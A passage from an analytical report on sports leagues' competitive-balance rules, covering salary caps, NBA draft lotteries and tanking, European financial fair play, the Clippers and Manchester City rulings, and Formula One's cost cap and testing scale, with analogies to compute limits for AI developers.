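| MLB | 1.81 | 0.057 | 0.083 | 48.5 | 0.06 |
| NHL | 1.98 | 0.172 | 0.143 | 66.1 | 0.09 |
| NBA | 2.72 | 0.249 | 0.175 | 66.9 | 0.14 |

After adjusting for luck, NFL teams are about as unequal as NBA teams, so luck largely explains the NFL's apparent balance despite its very unequal markets.

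City size may also exaggerate the differences between NFL teams. Gonzalez-Eiras and colleagues write that NFL teams pool 61% of their revenue, including all national broadcasting income. A team in a small city like Green Bay therefore loses less from its location than its population would suggest. Rascher and Schwarz note that the league also schedules some weak teams against each other, so even they have a chance to win some games.

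Hockey's record is harder to interpret. Its average Noll–Scully ratio fell from 2.58 in the 1970s to 1.62 in the 2010s, then rose to 2.12 in the 2020s. The initial fall overstates the cap's effect, because the 1970s were unusual, with the league adding many new teams, and the cap did not arrive until 2005. The 2020s average covers only a few seasons, but the cap and floor were in force throughout them, so equal access to payroll was not enough to preserve the earlier gains in parity. Teams with similar payrolls can differ greatly in how well they choose and develop players.

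### Champions before and after the caps

Lists of champions are a more direct test of lasting dominance. The table compares all Super Bowls before the NFL's cap with all those since, and the NHL's 21 titles under its cap with the previous 21.

| League and seasons | Titles | Different champions | Titles won by the defending champion | Most titles for one team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFL before the cap, 1966–1993 | 28 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
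| NFL since the cap, 1994–2025 | 32 | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| NHL before the cap, 1983–84 to 2003–04 | 21 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| NHL since the cap, 2005–06 to 2025–26 | 21 | 13 | 3 | 3 |

Titles spread a little more widely in both leagues after the caps began. If every NFL team had been equally likely to win each year, about 18 different teams would have won titles before the cap and 20 since. The NFL moved only slightly closer to that standard. Repeat champions became less common there, although chance alone would produce a fall at least this large about one time in six.

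The cap did not prevent long periods of dominance. The New England Patriots reached nine Super Bowls in the 18 seasons from 2001 to 2018 and won six of them. The Kansas City Chiefs then reached five in the six seasons from 2019 to 2024 and won three. One of these two teams played in 15 of the 25 Super Bowls from the 2001 season to the 2025 season. Both had an outstanding quarterback and a long-serving head coach, and the cap does not cover coaches' pay.

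Hockey's great dynasties ended well before the salary cap. Montreal won four titles in a row from 1976 to 1979, the New York Islanders won the next four, and Edmonton won five of the seven from 1984 to 1990. In the 14 seasons between then and the cap, eight different teams won the title and two champions repeated. The first 14 seasons under the cap were much the same, with nine different winners and one repeat.

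The Carolina Hurricanes won their second NHL title in 2026, 20 years after their first. But strong teams tend to stay strong. Colorado and Tampa Bay both reached the playoffs in each of the nine seasons to 2026. About half the league qualifies each year, so an average team would have roughly a 1 in 500 chance of qualifying nine times in a row.

### How strongly money buys wins

A payroll rule can only equalise results to the extent that results depend on payroll. Gonzalez-Eiras and colleagues estimated this link for each sport from more than 19,500 regular-season games played over four seasons. In their model, if two teams hire amounts of talent S₁ and S₂, the first team's chance of winning is:

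P = S₁^α / (S₁^α + S₂^α)

The exponent α measures how strongly winning depends on talent. When α is zero, every game is a coin flip, and as α rises, the more talented team wins more often. With payroll as the measure of talent, α was estimated at 1.54 in the NBA, 0.98 in the NFL, 0.74 in the NHL and 0.16 in MLB. At these values, a team with twice its opponent's payroll would win about 74% of games in basketball, 66% in American football, 63% in hockey and 53% in baseball.

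They use these differences to explain why leagues have different rules. A team that hires more talent gains partly by making its rivals worse off, but it ignores their losses when deciding how much to spend. Teams are more tempted to overspend where talent has more effect on results, so the league as a whole gains more from limiting spending. Leagues with a higher α should therefore regulate more.

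The NBA, NHL and MLB fit this order. The NFL does not, since it has the strictest rules but only the second-highest α. But the NFL estimate is imprecise, and without an adjustment for injured quarterbacks, payroll has no significant effect on NFL results. Four leagues are too few to confirm the theory, which also assumes that leagues aim to maximize total profit. A league that followed the theory would choose its rules to restrain spending, and any gain in balance would be a by-product.

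The estimates also conflict with the forecast that baseball would benefit greatly from a cap and floor. If α is 0.16, differences in payroll explain only about 5% of the variation in baseball teams' records. Making every payroll equal would lower the Noll–Scully ratio from 1.81 to about 1.77, compared with 1.27 in the forecast. The true effect is probably larger than 0.04, because baseball clubs pay good young players far below their market value, which makes payroll a poor measure of talent and biases the estimate of α towards zero. Even so, the forecast drop is more than ten times as large, which is a good reason to distrust the forecast.

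Likewise, a cap on compute would narrow the gaps between AI developers only to the extent that differences in compute explain those gaps.

### Why the caps are legal

An agreement among competing employers to limit pay would normally break American antitrust law. Leagues avoid this by negotiating their caps with a players' union. Courts exempt the results of collective bargaining from antitrust challenges because labour law encourages employers and unions to negotiate pay and working conditions.

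Rascher and Schwarz describe how the NFL's cap came out of a fight over this exemption. After a failed strike in 1987, the players sued over limits on free agency. An appeals court ruled in *Powell v. NFL* (1989) that the league was still immune, even though the labour agreement had expired, because the players still had a union. The players then gave up their union status, sued again, and won in *McNeil v. NFL* (1992). A settlement then restored the union, and the 1993 labour agreement gave players free agency along with a cap and a floor.

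In *O'Bannon v. NCAA*, college athletes, who had no union, challenged the limits that colleges had jointly placed on their pay. The colleges argued that the limits protected competitive balance, but the trial court found that they did not, and the appeals court agreed.

The labour exemption would not protect an agreement among AI developers to limit the chips they buy, since chips are not labour. The developers would need another legal basis, such as a law that required or permitted the limit.

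## Basketball: helping the worst teams and the incentive to lose

The NBA has a looser salary cap than the NFL or NHL and relies more on its draft to help weak teams. The draft gives those teams first choice of new players, which also gives them a reason to lose. In May 2026 the league adopted its second overhaul of the draft rules in a decade, because more and more teams were losing on purpose.

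### The soft cap, the tax and the aprons

The NBA has had a soft salary cap since 1984. A team can exceed it to re-sign its own players and to make some smaller signings. In 2025–26 the cap was $154.6 million, and teams paid luxury tax on payroll above $187.9 million. The tax starts at $1 for each dollar above that threshold, or $3 for teams that pay it repeatedly, and the rate rises with the excess.

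A rich owner can treat a luxury tax as the price of winning, as those of Golden State and the Los Angeles Clippers regularly did (Front Office Sports, 2025). The 2023 labour agreement therefore added penalties that an owner can't avoid by paying. It set two higher payroll thresholds, called aprons, which were $195.9 million and $207.8 million in 2025–26. A team above the second apron cannot combine several players' salaries to trade for one more expensive player, and it cannot trade its first-round pick seven years ahead. It can keep an expensive roster but has few ways to improve it. Davis and colleagues found that luxury taxes were associated with worse competitive balance in basketball, but their data end in 2023 and do not cover these penalties.

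The NBA also limits each player's pay to a maximum of 25% to 35% of the salary cap, depending on experience. Rottenberg's invariance principle assumes that the team that values a star most can outbid the others. When every team must stop at the same maximum, it matters more which team drafts him. That team also pays him on a fixed scale for up to four seasons and can later offer him a longer contract than any rival.

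### Why one star matters so much

A star can usually affect a basketball game more than a baseball or football game. Only five players per team are on the court at once, and a star usually plays about three quarters of the game, whereas a baseball hitter bats once in every nine turns and most football players play only on offence or only on defence. A basketball team also has around 100 possessions in a game, so luck evens out more than in a sport with few scoring chances. This fits the finding of Gonzalez-Eiras and colleagues that payroll affects results more in the NBA than in the other three leagues.

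Great players are also scarce. In *The Short Supply of Tall People* (2005), Berri and colleagues argued that basketball is unusually unbalanced because few people are both very tall and highly skilled. Some teams therefore have to use much weaker players.

### How help for weak teams rewards losing

Help that depends on rank pays a team to fall in rank. Suppose Hₖ is the expected value of the draft pick that goes to the team with the k-th worst record. By losing enough to drop one place, the team gains:

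Hₖ₋₁ − Hₖ

A team with a chance at the playoffs has good reasons to keep winning, but one already out of contention gives up little by losing. Losing on purpose to get the help reserved for weak teams is called tanking. The incentive to tank is strongest when the draft gives the lowest-ranked teams much more help than the teams just above them, which is also when it does the most for the weakest teams.

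The NBA assigns its top picks by lottery to weaken the incentive to lose. From 2005 to 2018, the team with the worst record had a 25% chance of the first pick, and the fifth-worst had 8.8%. In 2019 the league flattened the odds, giving each of the three worst teams a 14% chance and the fifth-worst 10.5%.

For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that the first pick brings a team 20 extra wins over several years, the second 14, the third 12, the fourth 10, and each later pick one fewer than the pick before. The full lottery odds then give these expected values:

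| | Worst record | Fifth-worst record | Gain from finishing worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of first pick, 2005–2018 | 25.0% | 8.8% | 16.2 points |
| Chance of first pick, 2019–2026 | 14.0% | 10.5% | 3.5 points |
| Expected extra wins, 2005–2018 | 13.7 | 10.2 | 3.5 |
| Expected extra wins, 2019–2026 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 1.6 |

The 2019 reform left much of the incentive to lose in place. Flattening the odds cut the worst team's advantage in the lottery for the first pick by almost 80%, but it cut the total gain from finishing worst by only about half. The worst team still could not pick later than fifth, while the fifth-worst could fall to ninth.

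### Do teams lose on purpose?

*Losing to Win* (Taylor and Trogdon, 2002) compared three seasons with different draft rules. In 1983–84 the worst team in each conference took part in a coin toss for the first pick. In 1984–85 every team that missed the playoffs had an equal chance, so an eliminated team gained nothing by losing more. By 1989–90 the lottery again favoured the teams with the worst records.

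They estimated each team's chance of winning a game after allowing for the quality of both teams and home advantage, then checked whether eliminated teams did worse than expected. In 1983–84, the odds that an eliminated team would lose were about 2.5 times those of a comparable playoff team. The difference disappeared under the equal lottery and returned in 1989–90, when the odds were about 2.2 times as high. Low morale could explain poor results in any one season, but it doesn't explain why the difference appeared only when teams were rewarded for losing.

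One season under each rule is a small sample. *Tournament Incentives, League Policy, and NBA Team Performance Revisited* (Price, Soebbing, Berri and Humphreys, 2010) extended the test to 1977–2007, when the draft rules changed several more times. It also found that teams were more likely to lose late in the season when the rules rewarded a last-place finish most.

Whether tanking works is less clear. In *Does It Pay to Build Through the Draft in the National Basketball Association?*, Motomura and colleagues (2016) related teams' results to the number and position of their picks in earlier years. Teams that relied heavily on the draft did not generally become winners, and good management mattered more. But the teams with the most high picks are often the worst run, which makes the draft look less useful than it is. An average can also hide the rare pick that transforms a team, which may be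 the pick a tanking team is hoping for.

Recent finalists have taken both routes. Front Office Sports described Oklahoma City's path to the 2025 championship as "from tanking to a title". Sports Illustrated's *New Lottery Changes will make it Harder to Build Through NBA Draft* notes that San Antonio reached the 2026 final after three top-five picks in a row. The New York Knicks beat San Antonio with main players who had arrived through trades and free agency.

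### The 2026 reform

Tanking increased after the odds were flattened. CBS Sports counts as many as nine teams that arguably tanked in 2025–26, when the coming draft class was unusually strong. The league fined Utah $500,000 and Indiana $100,000 for what Bellus (2026) calls "overt tanking" in *How will the new NBA lottery rules affect tanking and team totals?* These fines were small compared with the value of the first pick. If a team values that pick at $50 million, a $500,000 fine offsets only a one-percentage-point increase in its chance of getting it.

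In May 2026 the owners voted 29–1 for a new lottery that starts with the 2027 draft. It involves the play-in, a short tournament in which the teams placed seventh to tenth in each conference compete for the last playoff places. Hoops Rumors (2026) lists the new odds:

| Finish | Lottery balls per team | Chance of first pick per team |
|---|---|---|
| Three worst records | 2 | 5.4% |
| The other seven teams outside the play-in | 3 | 8.1% |
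| Ninth and tenth in each conference | 2 | 5.4% |
| Losers of the two games between seventh and eighth | 1 | 2.7% |

The lottery now decides all of the first 16 picks, and the three worst teams can fall as far as 12th. No team may win the first pick two years in a row or a top-five pick three years in a row. Teams may no longer trade a future pick on the condition that they keep it if it falls between 12th and 15th, because such a deal can give them a reason to lose. The first 16 picks of the second round reverse the lottery order. The league office can punish tanking by reducing a team's lottery odds or moving its pick. These rules expire after the 2029 draft unless the owners renew them.

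For the first time, finishing last lowers a team's chance of the first pick. But the draft now does much less for the weakest teams, including those that are bad despite trying their best. The teams with the three worst records together had a 60.5% chance of the first pick before 2019 and 42% from 2019 to 2026. From 2027 they will have 16.2%.

The same conflict would arise if a government gave trailing AI developers priority access to chips. A developer could lower its rank by delaying the release of its best model. It would lose sales, but it could still use the model internally, whereas a basketball team that rests its stars gets nothing from them. Ranking developers by their resources, such as their share of compute, would be harder to manipulate than ranking them by their released models.

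### Early signs

Most forecasters expect less tanking at the very bottom of the standings. According to *NBA's new lottery gives teams reason to compete* (Amico, 2026), John Hollinger of The Athletic concluded that the reform should greatly reduce the incentive to lose, apart from some unusual cases. Bellus reported in October that bookmakers' predicted win totals pointed to a more even season.

The incentive to lose may have shifted to teams higher in the standings. Ziller (2026), in *Watching for drop-outs*, expects the main risk to come from teams that could reach the play-in but choose to miss it. A team that drops from tenth to eleventh in its conference raises its chance of the first pick from 5.4% to 8.1%. It gives up a place in the play-in tournament, where it would have to win twice to reach the playoffs.

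On 1 December, Engelmann (2026) wrote in *The Lottery Math That Could Shut Down the NBA Trade Deadline* that more teams seemed to be trying to win than in recent years. This is weak evidence so far, because teams have usually tanked in the second half of the season.

The reform did not stop strong teams from getting the help meant for weak ones. In early December, Houston was tied for the league's best record and also had the best odds of the first pick in 2027 (Amico, 2026, *Rockets, tied for NBA's best record, have highest odds for No. 1*). A leading team can have those odds only by acquiring other teams' picks, and Rottenberg's invariance principle predicts such trades.

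### Eight champions in eight seasons

The Knicks' title in June 2026 made them the eighth different champion in eight seasons, the longest such run in NBA history. They followed Toronto, the Los Angeles Lakers, Milwaukee, Golden State, Denver, Boston and Oklahoma City. By contrast, only ten teams won titles in the 32 seasons from 1987 to 2018 (Enjoy Basketball, 2026). Even if all 30 teams were equally strong, eight seasons would produce eight different champions only about 36% of the time.

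The aprons may have contributed to parity by making a winning team expensive to keep together. Boston won the championship in 2024 and a year later traded away two important players, Jrue Holiday and Kristaps Porziņģis, largely to get its payroll below the second apron. Front Office Sports argued in 2025 that the rules had worked if their aim was parity.

The dates weaken this argument, because five of the eight titles came before the second apron existed. It can have influenced at most the last three. Those three champions had all gone at least five years without a title, but the same was true of the champions of 2014, 2015 and 2016, and Golden State then won in 2017 and 2018. The aprons may well make a new dynasty less likely, but three seasons are too few to tell.

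A league can also have a new champion every year and still be unequal. During the NBA's run of new champions, tanking made the worst teams worse, and in 2024–25 Oklahoma City won 68 of its 82 games while Utah won 17.

### The Clippers ruling

Limits on pay give teams a reason to reward stars outside their contracts. In September 2026 the NBA ruled that the Clippers had done this for Kawhi Leonard. The league's rules bar a team from arranging endorsement deals for its own players, because a sponsor could then pay part of a player's salary without the money counting towards the salary cap.

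Wachtell Lipton's *Summary Report of Independent Investigators Concerning the LA Clippers and Kawhi Leonard* (2026) found that the team had arranged deals with four companies that did business with it. Three of them, Boingo, Daktronics and Lockton, paid Leonard a total of $18 million by August 2021. Each of the three signed Leonard in 2020 and, in the same weeks, agreed to a consulting contract with the Clippers worth millions of dollars. Daktronics was competing to supply the scoreboard for the team's new arena, and a Clippers executive told it how much to pay Leonard.

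The fourth company, Aspiration, sold environmental services such as tree planting. It agreed to give Leonard $7 million in cash and $5 million in shares each year for four years, a total of $48 million. Its executives saw little value in the deal, but they expected the Clippers to give Aspiration enough business to cover the cash. The team then negotiated a separate contract with Aspiration, and the first draft set the team's spending at $7 million a year. The Clippers' owner, Steve Ballmer, approved that contract knowing that Aspiration had threatened to drop Leonard's deal without it.

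The NBA took away the Clippers' first-round picks from 2029 to 2033 and imposed a $30 million fine. It also suspended Ballmer for a year, one executive for six months and another for a year (Beck 2026, *The Clippers Are Screwed. The NBA Can Exhale*). Leonard had to pay $700,000, which several rival executives thought was far too little. The Clippers at first rejected the findings, but Ballmer dropped the fight within two weeks (ABC News 2026, *Steve Ballmer backs down on NBA punishment*).

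The league's commissioner, Adam Silver, said that fines and suspensions were not enough to deter other teams and that a penalty had to "go directly to competition", Sports Illustrated's *The Four Most Important Things Adam Silver Said in Press Conference* (2026) reports. The Clippers' history supports his claim. The league fined them $250,000 in 2015 for a similar offence involving another player, and they were breaking the rules in the same way again five years later.

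Violations were harder to detect than to punish. The NBA had questioned the Clippers about Leonard in 2019 but did not establish a violation. It opened the new investigation only after the journalist Pablo Torre revealed the Aspiration deal on his podcast in 2025. Investigators could require the team and the player to cooperate, but not the sponsors, and Lockton refused. A cap on AI compute would have the same weakness if a developer could pay an outside company to run experiments that did not count towards its limit.

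## European football: spending limits tied to revenue

European football leagues have no draft, and most have no single payroll limit for all clubs. Their main financial rule ties each club's spending to its own revenue, so the clubs with the most revenue may spend the most. The rule is mainly meant to keep clubs solvent, but critics argue that it also keeps the leading clubs dominant.

### How winning pays for more winning

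The major American leagues are closed, with the same teams returning each year however badly they play. In the Premier League, England's top division, the bottom three of 20 clubs drop to the division below and three clubs from there replace them. Relegation costs a club much of its television income, so clubs have no reason to lose on purpose. Clubs also buy players from one another for cash, at home and abroad, so a rich club can acquire talent quickly.

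The top clubs in the national leagues qualify for the Champions League, which UEFA, European football's governing body, runs alongside those leagues. Real Madrid won it in 2021/22 and collected €83.2 million in performance prizes, according to Moreno-Ternero and colleagues. UEFA distributed another 30% of the money based on clubs' European results over ten years, so clubs kept earning money from past success.

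Moreno-Ternero and colleagues prove that whether such prizes unbalance a national league depends on how many of its clubs receive them. For example, four clubs with budgets of 40, 30, 20 and 10 have a Herfindahl index of 0.30. A prize of 20 raises the index to 0.35 if the top club takes it all, and to 0.32 if the top two share it equally. Only an equal split among all four lowers the index, to 0.28. In practice, at most four or five clubs from any country reached the main stage of the competition.

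### Financial fair play

UEFA introduced its financial fair play rules at the start of the 2011/12 season. Oxera's *Assessing the financial regulation of European football clubs* (2024) describes how national leagues followed. The Premier League adopted its Profitability and Sustainability Rules in 2013, and around the same time Spain's LaLiga set up a unit that calculates each club's squad budget from its projected revenue.

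UEFA's original rules centred on a break-even requirement, under which a club could not spend more than it earned. *Has Financial Fair Play Changed European Football?* (Caglio, Laffitte and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as bringing financial discipline to clubs and protecting the industry's long-term viability. Clubs are prone to gamble because the rewards for a high finish are so large. If eight clubs each borrow hoping to take one of four Champions League places, at least four will miss out. Leeds United borrowed heavily around 2000, failed to qualify, sold its best players and dropped out of the Premier League in 2004.

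A spending limit tied to revenue can prevent insolvency without narrowing the gap between clubs. Petit (2014), in *"Financial Fair Play" or "Oligopoleague" of Football Clubs?*, compares Real Madrid, with revenue of €500 million, to Belgium's Standard Liège, with about €25 million. Under the break-even rule, Madrid may spend 20 times as much as Liège. A hard cap like the NFL's would give both clubs the same limit.

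The rule may also keep the same clubs on top. Suppose two clubs each earn 100 a year from their own supporters, the stronger one wins a further prize of 50, and both spend the permitted 85% of their revenue. The stronger club then spends 127.5 and the other 85. If the bigger spender always wins, the stronger club will win the prize every year, even though the two clubs have equally large markets.

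Without the rule, an owner could put 43 into the trailing club for a single season and move it into first place, and the prize would then keep it there. The owner's money would change which club leads, but the gap between first and second would soon be the same as before. Real football involves more luck than this example, and a well-run club can overtake a richer one, but the rule removes one of the fastest ways to catch up. A similar limit on AI developers, whose revenue helps pay for compute, would stop a newcomer from using investors' money to close the gap.

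### Champions before and after the rule

Peeters and Szymanski (2014) simulated the break-even rule in four major European leagues. They concluded that it could substantially reduce both payrolls and wages as a share of revenue, while strengthening the traditional top teams. They argued that the rule mainly shifts money without clearly benefiting consumers, and so might breach European competition law.

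The lists of champions give the prediction some support. The table compares the first 14 seasons under financial fair play with the previous 14.

| League | Different champions, 1997/98–2010/11 | Different champions, 2011/12–2024/25 | Most titles for one club, before | Most titles for one club, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Spain | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Germany | 6 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
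| Italy (no champion in 2004/05) | 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| France | 7 | 4 | 7 | 11 |

Titles became more concentrated in Germany, Italy and France, changed little in Spain and spread a little more widely in England. Bayern Munich and Juventus, which dominated Germany and Italy, were the kind of established club that the simulation favoured. France fits less well because Paris Saint-Germain had won only two titles before a Qatari state-backed fund bought it in 2011. Its dominance began with an owner's money, which the rule was supposed to restrict.

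A comparison like this also has no control group. UEFA applied its rule to every league at once, while television and Champions League income were growing, so we cannot use timing alone to separate the rule's effect from that of the growing income.

### Twenty-five seasons of the Premier League

Champions are a rough guide to strength because luck affects who wins and because a list of titles leaves out every other club. Li, Xu and Hu (2026), in *When Do Sports Leagues Stop Being Competitive?*, dealt with both problems by modelling all 9,500 Premier League matches from 1995/96 to 2019/20. Their model gives each club a strength, θ, for each season. When club i hosts club j, its chance of winning is:

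P(home win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ + h − 0.65)))

Here h is that season's home advantage, and the 0.65 leaves room for draws. Imbalance is the sum of the gaps in strength between all 190 pairs of clubs:

r = Σ |θᵢ − θⱼ|

If every club were equally strong, r would be zero. The model can give two clubs exactly the same strength when their results do not distinguish them. It also groups seasons with the same value of r into eras, without fixing the number of eras in advance. Two seasons can therefore belong to the same era even if different clubs lead them.

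The best-supported version of the model has two eras. The value of r is 97.1 in the more balanced era and 155.4, or 60% higher, in the more stratified one, where the clubs are further apart. Under the model's formula, if two clubs are an average distance apart and neither has home advantage, the stronger one wins about 47% of matches and loses 24% in the balanced era, compared with 54% and 19% in the stratified era.

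All ten seasons up to 2004/05 fall in the balanced era. The league moved to the stratified era in 2005/06 and returned to balance only once, in 2010/11. Li and colleagues point out that 2010/11 also stood out in an earlier model by Basini and others, which gave a 79.9% probability that the clubs formed a single group that season. For the seasons on either side, the model gave a probability of more than 95% that they formed two.

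The clubs at the top changed even though the league stayed stratified. Manchester United, Chelsea, Arsenal and Liverpool led at first, and Manchester City and Tottenham joined them later. Leicester City won the title in 2015/16 and Liverpool in 2019/20, both in the stratified era. The league could also be unbalanced when the title race was close. In 2011/12, Manchester City and Manchester United finished level on 89 points, 19 ahead of third-placed Arsenal.

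Teams that finish with equal points can also differ in strength. In 2006/07, Arsenal and Liverpool both finished with 68 points, but the model rates Arsenal higher. Arsenal had beaten the champions, Manchester United, twice, while Liverpool had lost to them twice.

The number of eras and the timing of the change are uncertain. Two eras appeared in 67.4% of the model's random draws, and most of the rest had three. The model treats a gradual change as a jump from one era to the next, so the gap between the league's clubs may have widened more slowly than the single date of 2005/06 suggests.

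### What the dates say about the rules

The lasting shift came six years before financial fair play and eight years before the Premier League's own rules, so neither can have caused it. It came two years after the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich bought Chelsea and began spending heavily on players. However, the model does not include owners, television income or regulations, and Li and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than causal.

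Financial fair play did not restore balance to the league, which was in its stratified era in every season from 2011/12, the rule's first, to 2019/20. Comparing 2011/12 only with the season before, when the league was in its balanced era, would misleadingly make the rule look harmful, because the five seasons from 2005/06 to 2009/10 had been just as unequal. The rule might have locked in the existing gaps, had no effect, or kept them from growing, and the model can't be used to tell which.

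Li and colleagues ran the same analysis on 24,038 NBA games from 2004/05 to 2023/24, counting games with a margin of five points or fewer as draws. Again they found two eras, with the stratified one only about 25% more unequal than the balanced one. The NBA moved between them repeatedly:

| NBA seasons | Era |
|---|---|
| 2004/05 to 2006/07 | Balanced |
| 2007/08 to 2015/16 | Stratified |
| 2016/17 to 2017/18 | Balanced |
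| 2018/19 to 2019/20 | Stratified |
| 2020/21 to 2022/23 | Balanced |
| 2023/24 | Stratified |

Inequality in the NBA did not become permanent, which is roughly what one would hope for from a league with a draft, a salary cap and a luxury tax. But the NBA had all three throughout the period and was still stratified for 12 of the 20 seasons. It flattened its draft lottery odds in 2019. The first season after the change was stratified, the next three were balanced, and the league was stratified again by 2023/24. The comparison is suggestive at most, because it covers only two leagues and they differ in much besides their rules.

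The measure also misses dominance by a single team. In 2016/17, Golden State won 67 games and stood alone at the top of the model's ranking, but the season counts as balanced because 14 of the other 29 teams were about equally strong. A league could therefore look balanced on this measure even if no other team had a realistic chance of overtaking the leader.

### The new squad-cost rules

The Premier League replaced its rules at the start of the 2026/27 season. A club may now spend up to 85% of its football revenue on its squad, with revenue adjusted for profit or loss on player sales. It can exceed that limit by using a 30% allowance spread over several years, but must pay a levy when it does. A club that has used up the allowance faces a sporting penalty if it exceeds 85% again, according to the Premier League.

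The limit still favours the richest clubs. A club with revenue of £600 million may spend £510 million, and one with £200 million may spend £170 million. If both used their whole allowance in one season, the gap in their spending would grow from £340 million to £460 million.

In November 2025, clubs approved the rules by 14 votes to 6, the smallest majority that could pass them, according to *UTAN VALLAR* (2026), an Icelandic guide to the system. At the same meeting, they rejected a plan called anchoring by 12 votes to 7, according to JOE (2025). Anchoring would have capped every club's spending at five times what the bottom club received from the league's central income (beIN Sports, *Premier League clubs agree on new finanacial rules*).

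Anchoring would have set the same generous limit for every club. If the bottom club received £110 million, the cap would be £550 million. The 85% rule already holds a club below that figure unless its revenue exceeds about £650 million, so anchoring would have affected only the richest clubs. But unlike the 85% rule, it would have stopped their spending from rising with their revenue.

Chelsea had improved its accounts by selling two hotels and its women's team to related companies, SuperSport reports, but under the new system such sales no longer let a club spend more on players. The rules have not reduced overall spending. Premier League clubs spent a record of more than £3 billion on transfers in the summer of 2026. *FOMO drives Premier League clubs to new record summer spending* (Dalleres, 2026) attributes this partly to soaring revenue, while *Are financial rules fuelling the Premier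 League's record transfer spending?* (Hill, 2026) argues that the league's financial regulations encourage clubs to trade players. No season has yet finished under the new rules, so their effect on competitive balance is unknown.

### The Manchester City case

A limit tied to revenue gives a rich owner a reason to disguise his own money as the club's income. On 29 September 2026 the Premier League announced that an independent commission had found Manchester City guilty of doing this between 2009/10 and 2017/18. The commission found that sponsors paid only part of their agreed fees, and that the Abu Dhabi company that owned the club secretly paid the rest. Other sham arrangements hid some of the club's costs. In total, the arrangements improved City's reported finances by more than £900 million, or about £100 million a season.

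City denies wrongdoing. Hits Radio's *Premier League confirms Manchester City financial rule breach appeal will be heard* reprints the club's reply to the full 958-page decision. The club says that part of the sponsorship money came from the government of Abu Dhabi, not from its owner, and that the league's rules permitted this. It also says the commission wrongly rejected its evidence.

The case has taken so long that any penalty will come at least eight years after the last season involved:

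| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | The league opens its investigation |
| February 2023 | The league brings charges |
| September to December 2024 | The commission hears the case |
| September 2026 | The league announces the guilty findings |
| October 2026 | City appeals |
| 6 December 2026 | The league publishes the full decision |
| 2027 | The appeal board is due to rule; any penalty would follow |

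City caused part of the delay. The commission found that the club had made "concerted efforts to stop and frustrate" the investigation. UEFA had already banned City from European competition for two years in February 2020, but the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the ban five months later. It held that most of the alleged breaches were either unproven or too old to punish.

The Premier League can act faster when a club's own accounts show a breach. It charged Nottingham Forest in January 2024 with exceeding its permitted losses, and a commission deducted four points two months later. Everton also lost points that season. Enforcement was therefore slower against the club that, according to the commission, concealed its overspending than against clubs that reported theirs. If a ruling on an AI developer's hidden compute took as long, it would come many model generations too late.

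City won three league titles during the nine seasons and five of the next six. If the findings survive the appeal, the clearest recent example of a club breaking into the English elite will also be a case of evading the spending rules. That would support the argument that those rules protect established leaders. The appeal should begin in mid-December. *Manchester City appeal expected in December* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that if the appeal fails, the commission can impose penalties ranging from a fine to a points deduction or worse. *Manchester City charge leak raises prospect of years of appeals* (Brown, 2026) adds that rival clubs may seek compensation.

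## Formula One: a spending cap and less testing for the leaders

Formula One teams design their own cars, so much of the competition is in engineering, and since 2021 two rules have restricted that work. A cost cap sets the same spending limit for every team, regardless of revenue. A sliding scale allows the leading teams less wind-tunnel testing and computer simulation than the teams behind them. The sliding scale is the closest parallel in sport to rationing compute, because the governing body has to meter processor time.

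Ten teams competed each season until Cadillac became the eleventh in 2026. Each team enters two drivers, who score 25 points for a win, 18 for second place and fewer for each place down to tenth. The team with the most points wins the constructors' championship, and a separate title goes to the driver with the most points.

### The cost cap

Before the cap, the richest teams spent several times as much as the poorest. In 2019, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2023), Mercedes spent about $484 million and won the title, while Williams spent $141 million and finished last. Mercedes also received about $177 million in prize money, compared with $60 million for Williams, so success helped fund future success, as in European football.

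The governing body, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), had planned a cap of $175 million for 2021. It lowered the cap to $145 million when the pandemic stopped racing in 2020, according to The Race's *How F1 teams broke the ground effect era*. The base cap then fell to $140 million in 2022 and $135 million for 2023 to 2025. It rose to $215 million in 2026, partly because the cars were completely new and partly because the cap now covers more costs.

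The FIA (2024) lets a team leave several items out of its 2026 total, mainly drivers' pay, the pay of the three most expensive other employees, marketing, finance costs and corporate income tax. Engine makers have a separate cap. With the pay exclusions, a rich team can still outbid the others for a star driver or designer. The 2019 totals probably include some of the excluded items, so the cap cut the richest teams' spending by less than it appears from the figures.

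Formula One sets no minimum for spending, and it may not need one. Williams, which spent so little in 2019, went over the cap in 2025. But equal spending does not erase earlier advantages, because a team that had built better facilities before 2021 could keep using them. GPFans' *Williams slate false equality of F1 budget cap* reports that in 2022 Jost Capito, then head of Williams, complained that teams had started "from a completely different level".

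### The sliding scale

Until 2020, every team could make up to 65 wind-tunnel runs a week. The new rules cut the baseline to 40 and adjusted it for each team's place in the constructors' championship. The range was narrow in 2021, from 90% of the baseline for the champion to 112.5% for the tenth-placed team. Since 2022, a team in position P has received:

Allowance = (65 + 5P)% of the baseline

The champion gets 70%, or about 28 runs a week, and the tenth-placed team gets 115%, or about 46. Any team below tenth, or new to the sport, also gets 115%. The same percentages apply to simulation. The FIA's *2026 Formula 1* (2026), which contains the current testing rules, divides the year into six periods of about eight weeks and sets these limits for each:

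| Championship position | Share of baseline | Wind-tunnel runs | New car shapes simulated | Processing time (million units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 224 | 1,400 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 75% | 240 | 1,500 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 90% | 288 | 1,800 | 5.4 |
| 7 | 100% | 320 | 2,000 | 6.0 |
| 10 or lower | 115% | 368 | 2,300 | 6.9 |

The FIA updates the allowances twice a year. It uses the previous season's final standings for the first three periods and the current season's standings at the end of the third period for the rest. Haas fell from sixth to eighth in the second half of 2025, which gave it 32 more runs and 200 more simulated shapes per period at the start of 2026 (The Race, *The aero restrictions each F1 team will face in 2026*). Each lower place adds the same 16 runs but reduces prize money, so teams have little reason to lose on purpose.

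The scale gives the runner-up slightly more testing than the champion, and the tenth-placed team much more. Suppose a team's progress depends on how many tests it runs and how much it learns from each. The tenth-placed team gains on the champion if it learns more than 61% as much per test (70/115), while the runner-up has to learn more than 93% as much (70/75). The rule should therefore help the slowest teams catch up more reliably than it unseats the leader.

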